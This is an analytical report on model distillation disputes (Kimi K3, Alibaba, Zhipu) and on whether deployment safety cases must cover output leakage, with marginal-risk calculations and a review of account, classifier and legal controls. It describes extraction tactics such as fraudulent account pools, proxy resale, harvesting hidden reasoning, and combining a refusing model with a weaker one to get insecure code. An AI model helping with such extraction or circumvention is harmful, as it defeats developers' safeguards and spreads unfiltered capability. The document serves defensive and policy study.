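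The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US used the allegations to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. They described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In July the ministry had claimed that many US companies distil Chinese models.

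The charge of a double standard is partly fair, since US developers treat distillation as normal when they own the teacher model or have permission. But most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can usually run one on its own computers without deceiving anyone. According to Chen and Li, the ministry defended distillation as a method but did not address the fraudulent accounts or the forwarding of customers' requests.

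None of the accused companies seems to have published a detailed answer to Anthropic's figures, and Moonshot did not respond when Scientific American asked it for comment on Kimi K3. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the accusations, because a company might not want to admit to breaking another's terms, or might see no benefit in arguing about logs that only its accuser can read.

The accusers also have a commercial interest, because Chinese open-weight models compete with theirs at a lower price and restrictions on those models would help them. Anthropic also supports US controls on exports of advanced chips to China. It argues that people are wrong to see the progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls don't work, because much of that progress came from American models. The controls look more effective if distillation explains more of the progress, so Anthropic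 has a reason to stress the effect of distillation on capability. That effect is also the part of its case with the least published evidence.

American companies disagree about distillation. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, called it "competition", according to Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026). Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it has a stake in the dispute, as Anthropic does. Critics also point out, according to Computer Weekly, that the companies complaining about distillation have themselves been accused of taking other people's work as training data. Those accusations are relevant to whether the companies deserve sympathy, but not to whether rivals collected their models' outputs.

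### Does distillation explain Kimi K3?

The argument about capability has centred on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in July 2026. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

A week after the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If that is true, it weakens the case for distillation as the main explanation, because a company with more computing power can do more of its own training.

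*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers called the accusation political or reckless. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," referring to the time between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch on 15 July.

Xian is right that Moonshot could not have built K3 from Fable's outputs in two weeks, because the initial training of such a large model takes far longer. But developers usually fine-tune a model on selected responses near the end of training, and two weeks might be enough to collect some from Fable and use them. MiniMax had shown how quickly a company can switch to a new teacher model.

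Anthropic's own report casts some doubt on Kratsios's claim. It covers campaigns the company disrupted up to August and records Fable's involvement in only one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's. Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus models. Yet the NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. The agencies may know of collection that Anthropic missed or could not tie to Moonshot, such as transcripts bought from a reseller. But the public evidence that Moonshot learned from Opus is much stronger than the public evidence that it learned from Fable.

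OpenAI's later accusation doesn't help explain K3 either. The activity it described peaked in the last week of July, when K3 was already out. If Moonshot did collect those reasoning traces, most would have to be for a later model.

The models themselves provide some outside evidence. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper from August 2026, found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 continue reasoning in the style of US models more readily than other open-weight models do, though none of the models tested showed signs of having memorised US models' traces word for word. One would expect distillation to produce this resemblance, but the resemblance doesn't show how much of K3's ability came with the style. The imitation models of 2023 showed that a student model can pick up its teacher's style while learning little else.

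Lambert's general reasons for doubting that distillation drives Chinese progress also apply to K3, because a company that trains a model of this size must already have a capable training operation. Even the think tank CNAS (2026) makes a more limited claim than the agencies do, arguing that distillation helps China's AI industry remain "an even faster follower".

The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that distillation from Claude, probably with a large share from Fable, clearly contributed to Kimi K3's capabilities but is "nothing close to the whole story". It attributes much of the model's strength to its size, and notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, falls exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models.

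The trend is good evidence against the idea that Fable gave K3 a sudden boost, since a large boost should have lifted K3 above the line. But it does little to rule out gains from distillation in general. If the accusations are even roughly right, Chinese developers have been training on American outputs since 2024, and the trend line already includes whatever they gained. Measuring that gain would require training comparable models with and without the collected data. Moonshot is in the best position to do that but has little reason to publish the result.

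## Whether a deployment's safety argument must cover leakage

A developer about to deploy a capable model has to write its safety case now, even though outsiders can't tell how much Moonshot's models gained from Claude. If the developer leaves leakage out of the case, it is assuming that student models add no risk.

### The missing premise

A safeguard argument for a closed model runs roughly like this:

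1. Without its safeguards, the model could help someone cause serious harm.
2. The safeguards stop nearly everyone from getting that help through the company's service.
3. If the safeguards weaken, the company will notice, and it will repair them or restrict access before serious harm results.
4. Therefore, deploying the model does not raise the risk of serious harm above an acceptable level.

The first three statements describe the model and the company's service. The conclusion is about risk to the world, and it follows only if people can't use the dangerous capability outside that service. Keeping the weights secret gives developers a reason to believe this, but output leakage can make it false even if nobody steals the weights.

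*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains a full argument of this kind for an imaginary AI assistant. One of its claims is that the assistant can push risk above the limit only by helping novices along one specified route to harm. Taken literally, this claim rules out leakage, because improving somebody else's model would be another way to raise the risk. But the evidence for the claim is experts' assessment of tests of the assistant's own dangerous capabilities, and those tests can't measure what a student model would learn from the assistant's harmless answers.

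Another claim is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the deployment lasts. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by saying that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. But a distiller does not need to remove them, because the claim can stay true while people use a student model that never had those safeguards.

### What changes once there is a student

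Clymer and colleagues also give a mathematical model of how safeguards reduce risk, which treats them as a cost in time. Suppose someone needs answers to $r$ dangerous requests and could get $Q$ answers a day from a model without safeguards. Getting the same answers from the safeguarded service takes an extra $E(r)$ days, which the person spends looking for ways round the safeguards. The chance of success with the safeguarded model, $p_{\text{post}}$, is then related to the chance with the unsafeguarded one, $p_{\text{pre}}$, by

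$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where the expression in each bracket is the total time spent. To take invented numbers, a novice who needs 100 answers and gets five a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards, with perhaps a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes another 180 days, the novice needs 200 days to reach the same 10%, and most people would give up long before that.

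A student that runs outside the filters causes no such delay. If its answers give the novice a 4% chance after 20 days, the chance stays at 4% however good the teacher's filters are, even if the company doubles the delay on its own service to 360 days. Clymer and colleagues calculate the assistant's effect as the risk with it deployed minus the risk without it, so their method can account for students. Their worked example, though, counts only the time that novices save or lose by using the assistant itself.

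Withdrawing a teacher model doesn't remove the students already trained on its outputs. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, someone finds a method that defeats all the assistant's safeguards at once. With their example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the limit. The company has committed to reacting within one month and can restrict access if nothing else works, so it acts in time. This plan works because restricting access to the assistant ends the danger. Once someone has published a student's weights, restricting access to the teacher only stops people from collecting more exchanges. A distiller could still use the exchanges they already have to train a better open-weight model next year.

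The student is also available to people whom the teacher's developer would turn away. The imaginary company in Clymer and colleagues' paper checks customers' identities, bans accounts and reports the worst cases to the police. It worries mainly about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Publishing a student's weights gives access to a wider range of people, whom Tse and colleagues divide into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A professional team can then remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to ordinary users.

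Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Small students are easier to run but usually learn less. A developer thinking about leakage therefore has to consider at least both a small student that many people can run and a large one that comes closer to the teacher's abilities.

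### Why inability arguments hold up better

An inability argument is less vulnerable to leakage because it doesn't rely on claims about the service. If a model can't do a dangerous task in thorough testing without safeguards, its answers contain little dangerous skill for a student model to learn. Most student models also perform worse than their teachers. If a model is well below the danger level, its developer can usually address leakage in a few lines of the safety argument.

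However, a student model can sometimes outperform a teacher, for example by learning from several. Suppose one model plans laboratory work well but knows little about a particular organism, while another knows the organism but plans poorly. Each fails a test of the whole task, but a student trained on the outputs of both might pass.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that combined models without any training. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, asked models for programs containing deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus, a strong closed model, never produced one, nearly always because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, succeeded about 3% of the time at best, even when allowed to do the task in parts. When Opus did the difficult, harmless part and Llama did the easy, harmful part, they succeeded 43% of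 the time.

The jump from 3% to 43% was the largest gain. Two other open-weight models, which completed about a quarter of the tasks alone, rose to 50% and 31% with help from Opus. GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the results, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large jump.

The experiment is better evidence against safeguard arguments than against inability arguments, because Opus had the ability and refused to use it. Jones and colleagues came closer to the inability case in a test with 130 hacking tasks, where a weaker model saw a stronger model's answers to related harmless tasks before attempting each one. This resembles distillation, except that the weaker model keeps nothing once the task is over. Mixtral, an open-weight model, succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with help from Opus. It reached 18% with help from Claude 3 Haiku, a much less capable model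 than Opus that also succeeded at most 11% of the time alone. This is weak evidence that two limited models can make up for each other's weaknesses, because with so few tasks the difference could be chance, and Haiku's low score partly reflects refusals.

Further training of the student is the other exposure. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally to learn it through reinforcement learning. If it solves a hard task once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of containing a success:

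$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 0.095$$

If distillation raises the student's success rate to one in ten, a batch of attempts will almost certainly include at least one success. The student can then keep improving without the teacher and may surpass it. A teacher that fails a dangerous task nine times out of ten could therefore look safe in a test and still make a student good enough to start improving through practice.

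Developers already allow for some such surprises. The hypothetical safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for further training that uses over a tenth of the computing power of the model's initial training. Goemans and colleagues warn that a government might have better training data than the developer used in its tests, so they suggest cautious capability limits. Both precautions concern further training of the developer's own model. A student may start from a different open-weight model that is already strong where the teacher is weak, so an inability argument needs a wider margin to cover students too.

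### How much risk a deployment adds

A deployment's safety argument should address how much the deployment adds to what people could do anyway. One objection is that textbooks also teach chemistry, and nobody asks their publishers for a safety case. This is partly right, because a developer shouldn't have to prove that its service is the only source of a dangerous capability when no company's service ever is. But textbooks are available with or without the deployment, so they don't count towards what it adds. Kaunismaa and colleagues also found that textbooks are a poor substitute for a teacher model.

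*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make the comparison, with a framework for estimating the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specifying a threat, establishing the existing risk, establishing the existing defences, looking for evidence that the release adds risk, considering how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and stating the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to estimate the marginal risk well. The same comparison also works for the outputs of a closed model.

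For leakage, the added risk by a date $t$ is

$$\Delta R(t) = H\,\bigl[P_1(t)-P_0(t)\bigr]$$

Here $P_1(t)$ is the chance that, if the deployment goes ahead, some student has reached the dangerous capability by date $t$ and people can run that student without safeguards. $P_0(t)$ is the same chance without the deployment. Both should also include models that reach the capability without a teacher, because they would cause the same harm. $H$ is the expected harm if such a model is available.

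The harm will be an invented $100 million for each year that such a model is available. Suppose first that an open-weight model already seems to match the closed one. If it certainly does, both probabilities are 100% and leakage adds nothing. But the tests might be wrong. Say there is a 10% chance that the open model lacks the capability after all and that, if so, distillation has a 30% chance of producing a student with it before next year. The chance is then 90% without the deployment and 93% with it:

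$$\$100\text{ million}\times(0.93-0.90)=\$3\text{ million}$$

All of the added risk comes from doubt about whether the two models are equivalent. A developer that relies on an existing open model therefore has to compare the two models on the specific dangerous capability, because similar scores on general benchmarks would not show that they match on it.

In the other case, no equivalent exists yet, but a rival is certain to publish one at the start of year three. If the closed deployment goes ahead now, there is a 40% chance that a student model reaches the capability a year earlier.

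| Situation and date | Chance with the deployment | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model probably equivalent, by next year | 93% | 90% | 3 points |
| Rival a year behind, middle of year two | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Rival a year behind, middle of year three | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The answer in the rival's case depends heavily on the date. A developer that looks only at the middle of year three can report no added risk, because a dangerous model would exist by then anyway. But in 40% of possible outcomes, people would already have had one for an extra year. To count that year, the developer can add up the difference over time, with $h$ as the harm per year:

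$$\text{added harm}=h\int_0^{\infty}\bigl[P_1(s)-P_0(s)\bigr]\,ds$$

When a dangerous model is certain to arrive eventually, the integral is the average number of years by which the deployment brings it forward. Here that is 40% of one year, so the added harm is $40 million. If the rival were three months behind instead of a year, the added harm would be $10 million.

"Someone else would have done it anyway" is therefore a good argument only when someone else would have done it soon after. The extra year may also be worse than an average one, because defenders have had less time to prepare. But a weak early student model might prompt defenders to start preparing sooner, which would reduce later harm.

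The formula simplifies by treating the capability as a threshold that a model either crosses or doesn't. A student that recovers part of the gap may be somewhat more dangerous without crossing any particular threshold, so a developer could do the calculation for several levels of capability. The probabilities would still be rough guesses, but a developer that leaves leakage out is assuming that $P_1$ and $P_0$ are equal, which is also a guess.

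### Leaving students to their own developers

The simplest way to deal with leakage is to make each developer responsible for its own model. A safety case covers one operational context, which Buhl and colleagues define as the "setting in which the model is used". A student model on somebody else's computer is a different model in a different setting. The student's developer can test it, but the teacher's developer may not know it exists.

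*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives this view some support. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety make sense only in a particular context. For example, the text of a phishing email is often ordinary, and the malicious part is the attachment or the page it links to, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer that can't judge the context of a single email can hardly judge every setting in which a student model might run.

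But Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that developers can ignore what happens elsewhere. They recommend assessing marginal risk and putting most defences where attackers use a model's outputs, such as in email scanners. Their argument could even support covering leakage, since a company releases its outputs into an environment that includes other people's models. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures do belong at the model level. Leakage is a good example of why both levels matter, because filters depend on the deployment, while the knowledge a student model has learned is available wherever it runs.

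Some developers of possible student models assess their own releases. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wrote its risk framework with Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The framework requires a developer to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through further training. It describes how Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. For this same model, according to Anthropic, Z.ai had sought other companies' answers to hacking challenges. A developer may therefore release a model carefully and still have distilled part of its capability from someone else's.

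The framework also shows how leakage could be left out of both the teacher's and the student's safety cases. It advises comparing a new open-weight model with existing tools and with proprietary models. Under the framework, a model that only repeats what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk, and models well below the closed frontier need only lighter checks. So the teacher's developer could leave others to assess student models, while the student's developer could point out that stronger closed models are already on sale. Setting the level of checking by distance from the closed frontier ignores whether a closed model's capabilities are behind safeguards, and capabilities behind safeguards arguably aren't "accessible".

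A more serious problem is that the student's developer may be the person who intends to misuse it. Fine-tuning of the kind in the chemistry study is cheap, and someone doing it to make a weapon won't write a safety case for the result. Leaving a student's safety to its developer works best when the developer is an established company with a reputation to protect, but it doesn't stop the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

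Buhl and colleagues' definition doesn't require this division of labour. They say a safety case should state which uses are outside its scope and may need to explain how the developer will prevent them. Most API terms forbid distillation by competitors, so the teacher's safety case is a natural place to explain how the developer tries to prevent it.

### Treating leakage as a hazard of the deployment

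Safety engineers would call leakage a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), researchers at the University of York criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want an AI safety case to cover a system's whole life, from early design to retirement.

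A safety case that covers the teacher model's whole life helps with leakage, because developers make some of the relevant decisions long before release, such as what the model learns and whether users will see its reasoning. But a student model can remain in use after the developer retires its teacher, so the case would still miss part of the risk if it left out students.

Feakins and colleagues describe the usual procedure for handling a hazard. The developer eliminates it if possible and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. The developer then records the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A company can't eliminate leakage while selling useful answers, so it would mostly have to reduce leakage and decide how much to accept, and the procedure requires someone to make that decision openly.

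Their example of a risk that nobody can remove entirely is a radioactive spill at a nuclear plant. A spill could harm people well beyond the fence, and it would be strange to leave that harm out of the plant's safety case. The comparison with leakage is imperfect, because radiation harms people without further action by anyone. A student model causes harm only after someone has trained it, made it available without effective safeguards and misused it. The need for each step makes harm less likely, and whoever takes the step shares the blame. That is a reason to assign a lower probability to harm from leakage, but not to leave it out of the safety argument.

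A critic might reply that, with a boundary this wide, the safety argument would have to cover endless paths, more than any developer could follow. For example, a student model's outputs can train another student model, and an engineer who learned something from a closed model can write a clearer textbook that later goes into training data.

The marginal-risk formula deals with part of this problem, because it depends on whether a dangerous model is available and doesn't require a separate account of every route to one. A student's student counts towards $P_1$ in the same way as a direct student. The engineer's textbook hardly matters, since she could probably have learned the same things elsewhere. For the routes that do matter, developers can use the safety engineering rule of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets them stop when reducing it further would take effort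 and expense grossly out of proportion to the benefit. People will disagree about where that point is, as they do in other industries.

Another objection is that this would count responsibility twice, once in the teacher's safety case and again in the student's. Double counting can happen. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of reaching a dangerous capability with data from two teachers, but no chance with data from only one. Each teacher's deployment adds 60 percentage points of risk, because withdrawing either would prevent the result. The two figures add up to 120 points, although the total risk is only 60%.

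A regulator would be wrong to add the figures together, but each is correct for the decision its developer faces. Marginal risk measures what a decision changes. It is a poor way to divide blame or compensation, which need a separate rule. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to work out who is accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and mention the principle of placing the duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For leakage, that could be the teacher's developer when someone is collecting outputs in bulk, and the student's developer when it is deciding whether to publish the weights.

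### Assessing all the available models

Separate safety cases can also count too little. Suppose that any one of three teachers would be enough, and that each independently has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous student. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.5^3=87.5\%$$

If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 75%, so each company can truthfully say that its deployment adds only 12.5 percentage points. Those three figures total 37.5 points, and the remaining 50 points of risk are missing from all three safety cases.

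Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the accepted level of risk rises with each release. They recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend in capability calls for a different threshold.

These problems are a reason to assess all available models together. Jones and colleagues recommend testing a model in combination with others and repeating the tests throughout its deployment, because any new release could create new risks. Such an assessment would catch both the student model with two teachers and the risk that each of the three companies attributes to the other two.

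Assessing combinations of models would also take a lot of work. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more, not counting groups of three or different kinds of training data. The assessors would have to choose a few combinations that seemed likely to be dangerous. No single company could assess even those very well, because it would need access to its rivals' models without safeguards and permission to train on their outputs. Government bodies such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute are better placed, and they already test some open-weight models for dangerous capabilities.

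Even a good assessment of this kind can't replace the teacher's own safety case, because it might show that the combined risk is too high without showing which deployment should change. The teacher's developer decides whether to put a new source of training data on the market, and it is usually the only party that can make that decision before any student exists. The developer lacks a reliable estimate of $P_0$, the chance that a dangerous model would be available anyway, and an outside assessment could supply one.

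A safeguard argument has to cover leakage if its conclusion is that the deployment is acceptably safe. A developer that can't estimate the effect of leakage could instead claim only that people can't get dangerous help through its service. That claim can be true whatever student models learn from the outputs, but it doesn't establish that the deployment as a whole is safe enough.

Even when a developer covers leakage properly, its safety case will sometimes become easier to make just after the world has become more dangerous, which looks perverse. This happens when another company publishes a dangerous open-weight model, because $P_0$ rises and the added risk from everyone else's closed deployments falls. Someone therefore also has to track the total risk.

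## Limiting who can collect outputs

The developer of a closed model can reduce leakage by controlling who gets the model's answers and how many they get. AI companies already had such controls to catch fraud and other abuse, and Anthropic has tightened its own since its first disclosures about Chinese developers. The controls work best against a company that collects answers in bulk through its own accounts, and are much less effective against someone who needs only a few thousand answers or buys them from someone else.

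### Controls on accounts and requests

CNAS divides a developer's evidence about its customers into four kinds: what they ask, who they claim to be, where their requests come from and how they behave over time. Each control depends on some of this evidence, and collectors can hide or falsify most of it.

Usage limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given period. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately hit the maximum, subscriptions used far more than their price suggests, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs would expose a campaign like Alibaba's, which at its peak sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Moonshot spread the customer requests it forwarded to Claude over thousands of accounts, so they averaged only about six per account per day, which looks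 like ordinary use. Some of those accounts were probably idle much of the time, so the active ones sent more.

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it finds signs that they are reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. A check ties an account to a person but doesn't show what that person does with the answers. One account that Anthropic investigated for biological research turned out to belong to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Checks also miss stolen API keys, since the key's rightful owner may have passed the check before the theft.

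Regional bans rely mostly on network addresses and billing details, which proxy services can disguise. For example, most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. People who can't buy access openly turn to resellers, so the bans also help to create a market in which distillers can hide. CNAS found that the most popular reseller of Claude's API on Chinese shopping platforms had made over 50,000 sales. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans as an ordinary business expense. If Anthropic sold directly to Chinese customers, this market might shrink, but distillers would also get access more easily.

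Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against a collector with thousands of them. Anthropic therefore uses metadata to link accounts, tries to work out which organisation controls them and bans them together. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In a biology case, a banned operator was back within days. Bans still delay collectors and cost them money, but they can't recover text that has already been collected. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained each student model in their chemistry study on 5,000 exchanges, a number that Alibaba could collect in less than two and a half minutes at its peak rate.

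Extraction classifiers flag requests typical of distillation, such as attempts to make the teacher write out its hidden reasoning. They have an advantage over the other controls because, as CNAS points out, a proxy service can disguise the customer but still has to send the request. They are less useful when the request is innocent. The questions that Moonshot forwarded came from real people who wanted help with their work, and a question about reaction rates looks the same whether a student or a distiller asks it.

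Distillers are also rare among customers, which makes even an accurate classifier hard to act on. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A classifier flags 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags 950 distillers' accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so the share of flagged accounts that belong to distillers is

$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%$$

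Banning every flagged account would shut out more than ten innocent customers for each distiller. If the developer bans only accounts that a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags, about 90% of the banned accounts will belong to distillers. This is a good reason to combine controls, and Anthropic describes its defences as layered. But real signals are seldom independent. A start-up that runs coding agents all night might trigger several at once without distilling anything.

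### Small collectors and second-hand transcripts

A large campaign gives a developer many chances to notice it because it sends millions of requests, opens accounts in batches and concentrates on particular skills. If each exchange had a one-in-100,000 chance of prompting an investigation, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would prompt about 160 investigations, while a collection of 5,000 would have about a 5% chance of prompting any.

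Collecting 5,000 outputs is well within ordinary use. A customer could request that many in a month at fewer than 170 a day, and a coding agent that sends 50 requests per task would reach the same total after 100 tasks. A limit low enough to stop someone from collecting 5,000 outputs would therefore make the service useless to many paying customers.

Small collections matter more for safety, as the chemistry study showed, than for commercial competition, because nobody can build a rival to Claude from 5,000 answers. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It doesn't say how many fewer, so developers can't use the finding to decide where to set a limit.

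Account checks cannot stop a company from buying second-hand transcripts, as SenseTime did, because the buyer never needs an account. Even if the developer had examined each original conversation as it happened, it might have found nothing wrong.

The developer can still find and ban a proxy service that records its customers' exchanges and sells the transcripts. A ban stops the service from collecting more transcripts, but the existing ones stay on the market.

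### Vetted users and withheld models

In a vetted-user programme, the developer checks people and institutions before giving them access to a powerful model or a sensitive subject. Anthropic concluded from its biology investigations that such programmes are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It designed its biology classifier to keep novices from building known weapons, and the classifier can't reliably distinguish an expert studying a new toxin to make a medicine from one studying it to make a weapon.

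Vetting could also reduce leakage, since the harmless answers closest to the weapons tasks helped student models most in the chemistry study. A developer could limit detailed answers on the closest subjects to vetted users, which could keep some of the most useful training data from everyone else while leaving most of chemistry open.

The programme would exclude some students and small companies with ordinary reasons for asking. It would also depend on approved users keeping their credentials and transcripts safe. A respectable employer does not guarantee that a user can be trusted, since at least one of the researchers Anthropic investigated worked in what it called a credible institutional setting.

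The strictest control is not to sell the model to the public. Anthropic has kept Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview from general release and says it has observed no attempts to distil them. Every campaign it found targeted generally available models. This is roughly what one would expect, because a fraudulent account doesn't give access to a model that ordinary accounts can't use. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but a small group of approved users is easier to monitor than the public.

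Withholding a model also sacrifices more than any other control. The company gives up much of the revenue from a model it has already paid to train. Customers lose the benefits, which for a model skilled at hacking include finding flaws in their own software before attackers do. Outside researchers have fewer chances to test it. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the losses from withholding Mythos, so outsiders can't compare them with the leakage it prevents.

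The protection also lasts only until someone else builds an equally capable model, as Zhipu may already have done for hacking with GLM-5.3. Some of a withheld model's capabilities can also leak through its developer's other products, for example if the developer distils it into a cheaper model and sells that model's answers.

### Sharing evidence between companies

How much a developer can learn about a collector depends on the route the requests take. The table follows CNAS's account and adds second-hand transcripts.

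| Route | What the model's developer can usually examine | Who else may know the collector |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Requests, account, network address and behaviour over time | Nobody needed |
| Cloud platform | Little or nothing | The cloud company |
| Aggregator | Requests, under the aggregator's credentials | The aggregator |
| Proxy service | Requests, mixed with those of other customers | The proxy's operator |
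| Bought transcripts | An earlier request from another user | The seller |

Cloud platforms leave a large gap in efforts to limit who can collect outputs, because they compete partly on privacy. Amazon's cloud business promises not to share customers' inputs or a model's outputs with the model's developer. This protects hospitals, banks and law firms, but also keeps the developer from spotting distillation. The cloud company has the evidence but less reason to look for it, since its business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. Several cloud platforms also sell access to open-weight models from the companies accused of distillation.

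Aggregators have a similar problem. OpenRouter, one of the best known, lets customers limit their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. Customers choose whether to turn this setting on, so it helps honest users comply but doesn't stop others from distilling models without permission.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their evidence. A collector that splits its requests among three companies may look like a modest customer to each, and only a comparison would reveal the whole campaign. The agencies also advise developers to detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies matched the tactics they observed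 to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and described several that the catalogue lacked. Shared terms make it easier for one company to recognise a tactic that another has reported.

Legal uncertainty slows this cooperation. Competitors that exchange information may worry about antitrust law. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, also restricts what providers can disclose about their customers. The act has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this covers sharing across a whole industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. That guidance concluded that properly designed sharing of threat information should not raise antitrust concerns.

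CNAS also proposes a way for companies to compare requests without revealing them. Each company would turn suspicious prompts into hashes, short codes computed from the text, and put them in a shared database. If two companies find the same code, they know they received the same prompt. Technology companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist material. It works for prompts that a collector reuses, but a standard hash changes completely when a single word changes, so it would miss many prompts that are only similar.

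The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, has begun sharing information among its members, which did not include Elon Musk's xAI when CNAS wrote in June 2026. The government could add information that companies can't easily discover themselves, such as who runs a proxy network or which organisation is behind a false identity. CNAS suggests that the NSA share this mostly in unclassified form, because few AI companies have staff with security clearances.

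### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

Beyond closing accounts, a developer has few ways to enforce its terms of service. It could sue an American competitor that breached them by training on its outputs, but a judgment against a company with no American assets would be much harder to collect. Someone who bought transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the terms.

Copyright is poorly suited to stopping distillation. US courts require a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright. If a person contributed enough for the text to be copyrighted, that person is more likely to be the customer than the developer, and the leading developers' terms generally give customers any rights the developers have in the outputs.

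Trade-secret law is more useful to a developer, though the developer would have to identify a secret. Answers on sale to the public are not secret, but hidden reasoning might be. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act permits reverse engineering but forbids acquiring secrets by improper means, including theft and misrepresentation. A developer would therefore have a better case against a company that used stolen keys and false identities than against a customer who bought answers openly and then broke the contract.

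Criminal law is more useful against the intermediaries. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that selling them may be a crime in many countries. But the people responsible are hard to reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a US think tank, thinks that computer-fraud and trade-secret law are probably not enough against extraction by state-linked groups.

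### The White House, Congress and sanctions

The US government began to respond formally in April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes two steps. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against model extraction on 22 April, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4 the next day.

The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with US companies, helping them coordinate, helping to develop best practices, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It creates no penalties. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares these steps to the ineffective measures the US took during two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He thinks the new steps will make some difference but won't stop the campaigns, and regrets that Kratsios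 left out the stronger tool of chip controls.

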